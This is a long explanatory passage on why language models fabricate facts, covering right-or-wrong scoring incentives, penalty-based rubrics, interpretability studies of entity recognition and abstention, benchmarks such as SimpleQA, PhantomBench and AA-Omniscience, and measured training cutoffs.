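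Authors list their books and articles on CVs and web pages, and several indexes usually copy the details. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect few singletons among references and see no statistical need for models to fabricate them. Yet models are notorious for doing so. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, while the 2026 paper suggests that neural networks represent such details poorly. Both explanations concern how models handle facts they have seen.

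### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guesses

Post-training methods reduce fabrication, but Kalai and colleagues argue that progress is slower than it could be because developers choose data, methods and models by their scores on tests that count only correct answers. On such a test, "I don't know" always scores zero, so any answer with some chance of being right, even a birthday picked at random, has a higher expected score. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure will get higher accuracy than the one that abstains.

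A penalty for wrong answers can remove this incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the model's answer has a probability *q* of being correct, then

**expected score from answering = q − (1 − q) × L**

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means that *q* must be greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold *t*, set *L* / (1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for *L*:

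**L = t / (1 − t)**

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as the 2026 paper states. With a penalty of 2, guessing would score better on average than abstaining at any confidence above 67%. A test can create the same incentives without penalties by giving *t* points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

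Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym usually matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry. A model can set the right threshold only if it is given the penalty. It can then guess when guessing is useful and abstain when errors are serious.

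### What happens when models know the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to show how accuracy scores discourage abstention. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The table shows the results without a stated penalty. Each share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the published net score (correct minus wrong).

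| Model | Correct, ordinary answers | Correct, with the check | Wrong, ordinary answers | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For the first three models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank all four lower for using it.

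When the question stated a penalty of 1 point, the check raised every score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. Scores also rose slightly when the question stated that there was no penalty. But the models then chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so this gain doesn't show that abstaining raises scores on such a test.

Without the check, all four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

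Instructions strongly affected how often OpenAI's GPT-5-mini guessed. Under ordinary conditions, it answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, so it was again less accurate than o4-mini but fabricated far less. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Its guess rate rose from about 25% to 98% with no change in its weights, while its miss rate fell only from 84% to 78%.

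This is good evidence that a model's guess rate can change independently of its knowledge, but weaker evidence that leaderboards caused models to guess. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can train a model to abstain while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with and without a penalty for wrong answers, then compare how often they fabricate.

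### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala argue that language models do not have to fabricate, although their paper's title may suggest otherwise, and Kalai and colleagues agree. A program would never fabricate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". The bound applies to calibrated models. Pretraining tends to produce these, but post-training can make a model less calibrated.

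In the birthday example, suppose a model has learned every birthday in its training data and abstains on the 20% of questions about people it has never seen. If the training text almost always answers such questions, the model abstains far more often than the text does, and δ is about 20%. This cancels the singleton rate, so the bound no longer requires any errors. The model's estimate of its own uncertainty can still be correct. It may assign every date a 1 in 365 chance and abstain for that reason, but its output no longer matches the distribution of its training text.

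Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether giving up calibration is enough. They measure a model's innovation rate, the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Fabrication requires innovation if the training data is free of errors. They prove that the reverse nearly holds as well under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, which are that true statements are a small minority and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. With a probability of at least 1 − ε,

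**fabrication rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / (ε × |U|))**

*K* is the largest possible number of true statements, and |*U*| is the number of statements missing from the training data. If the missing statements outnumber the true ones by 365 to 1, then with at least 90% probability, about 97% or more of the model's new statements are false. Spreading probability widely doesn't prevent this, because most of the statements covered are false, and neither does concentrating it on a few, because the model has no way to pick the true ones. In this framework, a model is certain to avoid fabrication only if it makes no new statements.

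Under the same two assumptions, one of the 2024 bounds has an error term that grows with the number of training documents, so the bound becomes useless once the training set is large enough. Kalai and Vempala removed the term by making a further assumption about how often unseen facts occur. Das and Srivastava remove it without this assumption, but their bound divides the missing mass by *K* + 1. With a missing mass of 20% and a million true statements, the lower limit is at most 0.00002%. Their result shows that more data alone can't guarantee that a calibrated model stops fabricating, but it doesn't show that fabrication must be common.

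According to Kalai and colleagues, a 2025 proof by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas shows that, for many kinds of language, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The proof allows for a model that avoids falsehoods by covering less. No training set contains every birthday, so a model will inevitably lack some, but it doesn't have to guess them.

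### How realistic the assumptions are

The proofs treat facts as random, which suits birthdays better than birthplaces. An Italian name makes an Italian city more likely, so a model can guess some unseen birthplaces correctly and make fewer errors than the bound for arbitrary facts implies. Kalai and colleagues stress other simplifications, which can leave out errors that the model would make in practice. Real training text contains mistakes, one fact can have many wordings, and users ask questions that differ from those in the training data.

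The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also rules out useful inference. A model that has read that a poet was born in Florence can correctly infer that the poet was born in Italy. In Das and Srivastava's framework, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the source of the training data never contains it. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, any true statement missing from Wikipedia is therefore a hallucination. The close link between new statements and false ones thus comes partly from the definitions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) similarly uses Kalai and Vempala's assumptions to infer that new statements are likely to be hallucinations.

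Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2024 bound on simple models that predict each word from the few before it, and on language models given examples in their prompts. They invented 10,000 records, each with a name, birth date, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. They drew training sets in which some records appeared more often than others, and counted a generated record as false if it was not among the 10,000.

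Miao and Kearns changed how unevenly the records appeared, which altered the share of facts seen once. In a separate test, they kept this share fixed and made the model less calibrated by giving some training examples extra weight. The results supported the theoretical bound, which predicts that the minimum rate of fabrication rises with the share of facts seen once and falls as miscalibration increases.

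But the simple models are a favourable test because the invented records have almost no patterns to learn. When Das and Srivastava repeated that part of the experiment, every new record the models produced was false, as they had expected. They then trained similar models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of the models' sentences that were new closely tracked the share that people and language models judged not to be reviews. A sentence can read like a review and still be false, so this test is weak evidence about factual accuracy.

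Applying the bound to a commercial model requires counting the singletons in its training data, which developers rarely release. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about everyday events might appear only once. They also point out that in many heavy-tailed distributions, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. If facts on the web follow this pattern, collecting more text won't reduce the singleton rate to zero.

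### Whether benchmarks have changed their scoring

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions seem to give an abstention 3 or 4 points, fewer than the 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

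Humanity's Last Exam reports whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this doesn't measure fabrication. A model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and receive a perfect calibration score.

The April 2026 paper repeats this review and reports no change in how the ten benchmarks score abstentions. Some developers and testers have added new measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so a guess raises the expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. AA-Omniscience reports the guess rate separately from accuracy. SimpleQA also distinguishes wrong answers from abstentions, but developers often quote only its accuracy figure, as Google did when it launched Gemini 3.

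Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding tests will be enough while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. They want existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench to include a stated penalty for wrong answers, so that a model scores higher for answering that it can't fix a program than for submitting a faulty repair.

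## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A model that can do this could fabricate less about rare facts without learning any more of them. Otherwise, it can reduce guessing only by abstaining roughly at random, so it would also withhold correct answers.

### Features for known and unknown names

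Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition inside two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite one of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

**x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b**

The directions *d* and the constant vector *b* are the same for every input, but the activations *a* vary, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Researchers call each direction a feature and work out what it represents from the texts that activate it.

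The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They treated a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. For each feature, they then compared activations at the last token of the name:

**separation score = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it**

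Reversing the subtraction gives the score for features that mark unknown names. The best features, in the middle layers, worked for all four kinds of names. One responded to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the "unknown" direction to its vectors, it declined nearly every question. Adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often. For example, it had declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer after they added the "known" direction.

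The added vectors were about twice as long as the ones they changed, so these tests show the effect of a very strong intervention. Removing the feature is a better test of its ordinary role. When the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in the "unknown" direction, the model declined to answer far less often. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

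The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained model, before any chat training. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a signal for unfamiliar names, which post-training connects to declining to answer. But the models don't report this signal reliably. When asked whether they were sure they knew an unknown name, they still leaned towards "yes".

The signal also affects recall. The attention heads that carry facts from a name to the final position attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names. A model that mistakes a rare name for an unknown one may therefore fail to recall a fact it has stored, as well as being more likely to abstain.

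### A default of declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model, with 30 million features in place of its feed-forward layers, and followed how the features influence one another. They then checked their explanations by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

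One example uses an invented name, Michael Batkin. The model completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definite record of him.

In the chat, sport-related features still push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that respond to chats in general activate this group, so it appears to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further.

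When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features linked to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The model then replies "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

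They also asked the model to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and it declined. For Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

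The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off its default of abstaining even though it couldn't recall a paper. It then gave a plausible title from the right field.

These are selected examples, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They needed strong interventions to change the answers, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The features they found are therefore only part of the mechanism.

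### Why half-familiar names may be riskier

If recognising a name is enough to make a model answer instead of abstaining, a half-familiar name could be riskier than an unknown one. As a name becomes more familiar, the miss rate falls but the guess rate rises, so their product can be highest for half-familiar names. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Name | Miss rate | Guess rate | Fabrication rate |
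|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Half-familiar | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Famous | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Some of Sun and colleagues' results fit this pattern. GPT-4's guess rate was about twice as high for popular entities as for obscure ones, while Llama 2's was slightly higher for obscure ones. The effect may therefore appear only in models that have learned to abstain on unfamiliar names.

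Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) give further indirect evidence in *KGHaluBench*. They asked 25 models for a short overview of a randomly chosen entity from the database Wikidata, including three specified facts. An automated check first tested whether the answer described the right entity, and a second check tested the facts in answers that passed.

Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed the first check in about 55% of the answers they attempted, compared with 12% for the strongest commercial models. The error rate for the specified facts fell less steeply, from about 52% to 27%. So stronger models recognise far more entities, but still get many details about them wrong. Around 40% of their answers contained exactly one error.

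However, the benchmark counts a missing fact as an error, so not all of these errors are fabrications. It also doesn't compare guess rates for half-familiar and unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues don't make this comparison either, since they discarded the names that fell between their two categories. A direct test would group names by how many facts a model can state about each and measure how often it guesses at the facts it doesn't know.

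### Signals for abstention that come too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how a model decides between answering and abstaining. They measured its preference just before it writes the first token:

**margin = score of the top token that could begin an answer − score of the top token that could begin an abstention**

A positive margin means the model prefers to answer. In 97.6% of cases across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

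The researchers mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions with no definite answer or with a necessary document missing. They measured how well the margin separated the two kinds using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.81, so the models had some information about which questions they could answer. But they preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

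To find the source of the errors, Nguyen and colleagues identified the attention heads and feed-forward layers with the most influence on the margin. These made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. Components that favour answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that favour abstaining. For the first 80% of the layers, the margin moved towards answering whether or not the model eventually abstained. Later components pushed it back towards abstaining, but often not far enough.

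This differs from the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which abstention is the default and recognition suppresses it. The two studies use different models, methods and types of question, since an unanswerable question need not contain an unfamiliar name. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their findings apply only indirectly to rare facts. But both studies describe competing signals, so a model can have a signal for abstaining and still answer.

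That signal may be more useful than the models' behaviour suggests. Nguyen and colleagues left the language models' weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on the outputs of the influential components to decide whether a model should abstain. The share of correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and the share of answerable questions on which the models abstained fell from 32% to 13%. The classifier also improved decisions on two sets of questions that were not in its training data.

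### Questions about things that don't exist

Another way to test abstention is to ask about things that nobody has written about. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 concepts by recombining parts of real ones. Some are terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and others are named events, works or places, such as the "Delta Air train crash". They kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search suggested that 4.6% of a sample might exist, but removing these did not change the findings.

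An invented concept has no correct date or place, so a model that supplies one is fabricating. The miss rate is therefore 100%, and the guess rate equals the fabrication rate. For example, when asked about the invented Delta Air train crash, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York.

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, using another model to judge whether each response was an abstention. They asked some questions that left open whether a concept exists and others that assumed it does. The table shows how often some of the models failed to abstain on invented terms, which for the first question means accepting that the term exists.

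| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where is it from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4% | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
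| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |

On the full benchmark, the six main models failed on 16% of the existence questions and 33% of the questions about meaning. Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected 94% of the invented terms when asked whether they exist, but explained 42% of them when asked what they mean. A model can therefore have enough information to doubt a term but fail to use that information. This matters because people who come across an unfamiliar term usually ask what it means. One exception to the pattern is Llama 3.1 8B, which did better on dates and places than on existence.

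Larger models were not always more reliable. In the Qwen 3 family, results generally improved up to 14 billion parameters and then worsened at 32 billion. On questions about the locations of invented events and other named entities, the failure rate rose from 16% at 14 billion parameters to 43% at 32 billion, higher than the smallest model's 33%. Llama's rate on the same questions rose from 4% at 8 billion parameters to 36% at 70 billion. These are only two families, and the two Llama models come from different releases, so size may not be the cause. But the results show that a model with more knowledge can still guess more often on questions where it has no relevant knowledge.

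Specialised training had mixed effects too. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B fabricated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. Medical and legal versions of Mistral 7B did worse than the original, and the legal one fabricated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms.

Invented concepts can stand in for rare ones to some extent. Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts, some with at most 15 matches in the document collection and others with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare ones, but at only 0.31 with the rate on common ones. The wording of the abstentions was also much more alike for invented and rare concepts. The correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal, since it would be just as high if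 models abstained exactly half as often on rare concepts as on invented ones.

An abstention can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and checked any specific claims in them about related subjects. In 11 of the 64, at least one claim was false or referred to something that doesn't exist.

### Accuracy and guessing in current models

The guess rates in AA-Omniscience show how the strongest models behave when they do not know an answer. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and each question has one short, exact answer. One question is about the heating value of a fuel made from coal, and the correct answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, and 28 counts as wrong.

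The benchmark's main result is a net score (percentage correct minus percentage wrong). Together with accuracy, it gives the guess rate:

**guess rate = (accuracy − net score) / (100 − accuracy)**

Models with the same accuracy can have different guess rates. In the first results, which Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but Grok 4's guess rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero.

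Since then, the highest accuracy has doubled. The table combines Artificial Analysis' April 2026 results, its September results and its latest figures, which come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. That version, launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on version 1.

| Date and version | Highest accuracy | Lowest guess rate |
|---|---|---|
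| April 2026, v1 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh effort), 57% | Grok 4.20 (reasoning), 17% |
| September 2026, v1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort), 67% | MiniCPM5-1B (no reasoning), 1% |
| December 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort), 79% | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort), 4% |

In all three sets of results, the most accurate model is not the one that guesses least. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort misses only 21% of questions, but with a net score of 67, it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. It therefore guesses on more than half of the questions it misses.

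Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort guesses on only 4% of its misses, so it fabricates on at most 4% of all questions. Its net score is no higher than 64, the third-best result, so its accuracy is at most about 66%. Fable gives more correct answers but fabricates at least about three times as often.

The guess rate can also fall sharply from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort and on version 1, while accuracy rose only modestly. OpenAI may have changed many things between the two models, but additional factual knowledge can't explain most of this drop.

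A low guess rate does not prove that a model can tell what it knows. A model that abstained on every question would have a guess rate of 0% and a net score of zero, and that score would have placed it fourth in November 2025. Some of the lowest guess rates belong to very small models, including MiniCPM5-1B and LFM3-1.7B, which may abstain on most questions. A model must abstain on questions it would get wrong and still answer the ones it would get right to show that it recognises its gaps.

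### What abstention costs

Some models leave many questions unanswered by abstaining. In Robertson and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS 20B declined 56% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%. GPT-5 declined only 10%, and when it answered, it described the wrong entity about as rarely as GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 probably knows more than GPT-5 mini, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the questions GPT-5 mini declined it could have answered correctly.

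In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results, GPT-5 mini answered nearly every question when told that errors carried no penalty. Compared with that condition, abstaining under ordinary conditions avoided an estimated 73% of its wrong answers and lost an estimated 27% of its correct ones.

The same results show that the model did not abstain at random. About 43% of the answers it ordinarily gave were correct, compared with about 9% of the extra answers, so its abstentions were a useful but imprecise guide to which facts it lacked.

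Yona and colleagues explain this drawback by distinguishing calibration from discrimination. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if 60% of its answers are correct, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones. Discrimination, which AUROC can also measure, is the ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

They calculate what a model must give up to cut its share of wrong answers from 25% to 5% by abstaining.

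| AUROC | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or higher | Less than 5% |

In a simulation of 1,000 questions with an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the wrong answers from 250 to 50 meant also withholding about 390 of the 750 correct ones. The simulation's AUROC values are realistic, since most methods in the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions.

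Ferrando and colleagues' result falls within this range. Besides the features for names, they found that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model has a feature that responds to text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The feature's activation just before an answer separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate the two perfectly, because their internal vectors often lack the necessary information. As evidence, they note that probes trained to detect true statements often fail on new kinds of questions, and that models sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. They also cite an experiment in which models learned to report their own deliberate rule-breaking but not their hallucinations.

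The opposing view is that the information is in the model and researchers need better ways to extract it. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier gives this view some support, since it raised the average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86. But it learned to detect unanswerable questions, which may be easier than detecting errors about obscure facts.

It is also unclear how many correct answers Gemini 4 Carbon withholds to achieve its 4% guess rate. Running it with and without a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5 mini, would show this.

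### Expressing doubt instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that a model can answer while expressing doubt, as an alternative to answering confidently or abstaining. They use the term metacognition for a model's general ability to recognize its own uncertainty and act on it. Their specific goal is faithful uncertainty, where the confidence a model expresses in words matches its internal confidence.

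A well-calibrated model that has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers will get about 60 of them right. If it abstains on all 100, the user loses those correct answers. If it states them all plainly, the user also gets about 40 confident errors. If it marks each one as uncertain, the user gets the correct answers and a warning that any answer could be wrong, but has to check all 100 to find the errors.

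Yona and colleagues argue that getting a model to express its uncertainty is easier than eliminating its errors, because the model doesn't need to know what is true. An uncertain model tends to give conflicting answers when asked the same question again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so a faithful answer would have presented any one of them as a guess, which would not count as a fabrication.

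Faithful uncertainty wouldn't prevent errors that a model makes consistently. If it names the same wrong paper every time, its internal confidence is high, so a faithful answer would also express high confidence. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge will remove them.

Users may also prefer confident answers. Yona and colleagues respond that a model can express doubt about a particular date or line of code without hedging the whole reply. Recognizing what it does not know would still be useful to a model that can search the web, because the model has to judge when its own knowledge is good enough and how far to trust a source that contradicts it.

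This ability is difficult to train because the right examples of "I don't know" depend on what the particular model knows. If the examples express doubt about a fact that the model has stored, the model learns to hedge without reason. Post-training also tends to make models overconfident, which can weaken the uncertainty signals from pretraining.

A model might also learn to hedge whenever a name looks rare, without using its internal confidence. To detect this, researchers would need to test the model on facts it reliably knows about obscure people and facts it doesn't know about famous people. A model that hedges only on rare names would express doubt about the facts it knows, and would give no warning when it attributes the wrong paper to someone famous, such as Andrej Karpathy.

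## Facts later than the training cutoff

If an event happened after a model's training cutoff, no training document describes it. The model can then answer a question about it only by guessing, by inferring the answer from older facts, or by reading it in the prompt. Inference sometimes works, as in an example from *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023). A model trained in 2021 and asked in 2023 for the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama series could correctly answer *Succession*, because the series had also won in 2020.

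The three explanations for fabrication predict different results for facts later than the cutoff. On the storage view, accuracy should fall over the last months before the cutoff, as documents become scarcer, and then stay at whatever level inference allows. Recall failure can explain little after the cutoff, since there is no stored fact to recall. Models should fail the encoding tests as well as the ordinary questions, and thinking should help only by improving the inference. On the guessing view, the miss rate for new events is close to 100%, so the fabrication rate nearly equals the guess rate and depends on how the developer trained the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues' singleton-rate bound doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text.

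### Why the stated cutoff misleads

Developers usually publish a cutoff date to warn users that answers about later events are unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cautions that this date does not guarantee what a model knows, and that knowledge can extend a few months past it. A model can also know less about events that happened well before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years and the training data includes only what they had written by then.

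A recent fact is rare in the training data, even if it later becomes famous. Suppose a court ruling has 50 documents on the web at the cutoff and 5,000 two years later, once textbooks and later cases discuss it. In the document-count experiments, BLOOM-176B's accuracy was 25% for facts with about 10 documents and rose roughly 10 points with each tenfold increase. At that rate, it would correctly answer about 32% of questions about facts with 50 documents and 52% with 5,000.

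Old copies of web pages make the problem worse. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested which version of a page a model predicts best. They took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a copy of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every copy, averaged the results for each month after dropping the extremes, and rescaled them:

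**relative perplexity = (perplexity that month − lowest month) / (highest month − lowest month)**

The month with the lowest value is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For three model families trained on a collection called the Pile, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023.

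Most of the old versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A 2023 crawl contains copies of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016, often on other websites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies with small differences in, for example, spacing or citation numbers. Removing duplicates can also make a model's effective cutoff earlier, as happened with a model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. The Pile deliberately includes its Wikipedia copy three times, and without the repeats, the newest text no longer outweighed the old.

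Much of a page's wording stays the same between versions, so a model with an effective cutoff in 2019 may still have learned many facts from 2022. But an early effective cutoff helps explain why models give outdated answers. If four out of five copies of a football club's page name the previous coach, a model that imitates its training text will usually name that coach too.

### Measured cutoffs in newer models

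Perplexity tests need access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates when the average score shifted.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, used 200 multiple-choice questions on financial news and data for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted a curve with a high level *H*, a low level *L* and a straight decline between a starting month *S* and a boundary month *B*:

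**accuracy in month m, between S and B = H − (H − L) × (m − S) / (B − S)**

The first four rows of the table give the drops that Pęzik and colleagues found, and the other five give the boundary months from FinCutBench.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | Partial drop in February 2023, sharp drop in May 2024 |
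| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | Partial drop in February 2023, sharp drop in December 2024 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

Even when the boundary matches the stated cutoff, accuracy can start to fall many months earlier. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its boundary. On the fitted curve, half of the eventual drop had occurred by February 2026. The storage view predicts this gradual decline. The boundary also varied by subject. It was March 2026 for market trends, June for industry news and August for economic policy, two months after the stated cutoff.

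The two OpenAI models at the bottom of the table knew some financial facts from after their stated cutoffs. Post-training data is a likely source, since developers can collect it later. The estimated date for GPT-6 Astra is precise, but the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from March to June across repeated analyses on resampled questions.

A developer may also give more than one cutoff. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data, which is the training cutoff in the strict sense. The measured boundary matches the February date, though with a wide margin of error.

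Asking a model for its training cutoff is less reliable than measuring it. Grok 4's answer was November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021, two years before its measured drop.

### Superseded answers

An outdated answer, such as the name of a former prime minister, was once true. It counts as a fabrication if the model presents it as current, even though the model invented nothing.

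Vu and colleagues tested language models for outdated answers with FreshQA, a set of 600 questions. Some questions have answers that never change, some have answers that change over several years or within about a year, and some contain a false premise. People graded the responses by both a relaxed standard, which checks only the main answer, and a strict one, which rejects any response containing a false or outdated claim.

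In April 2023, no model answered more than 15% of the fast-changing questions correctly under either method. GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of them and ChatGPT 16%, but FreshQA gives no credit for declining and rejects an answer that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff" unless the fact has clearly stayed the same. Its accuracy scores therefore show how often a model is out of date but don't distinguish warnings from confident errors.

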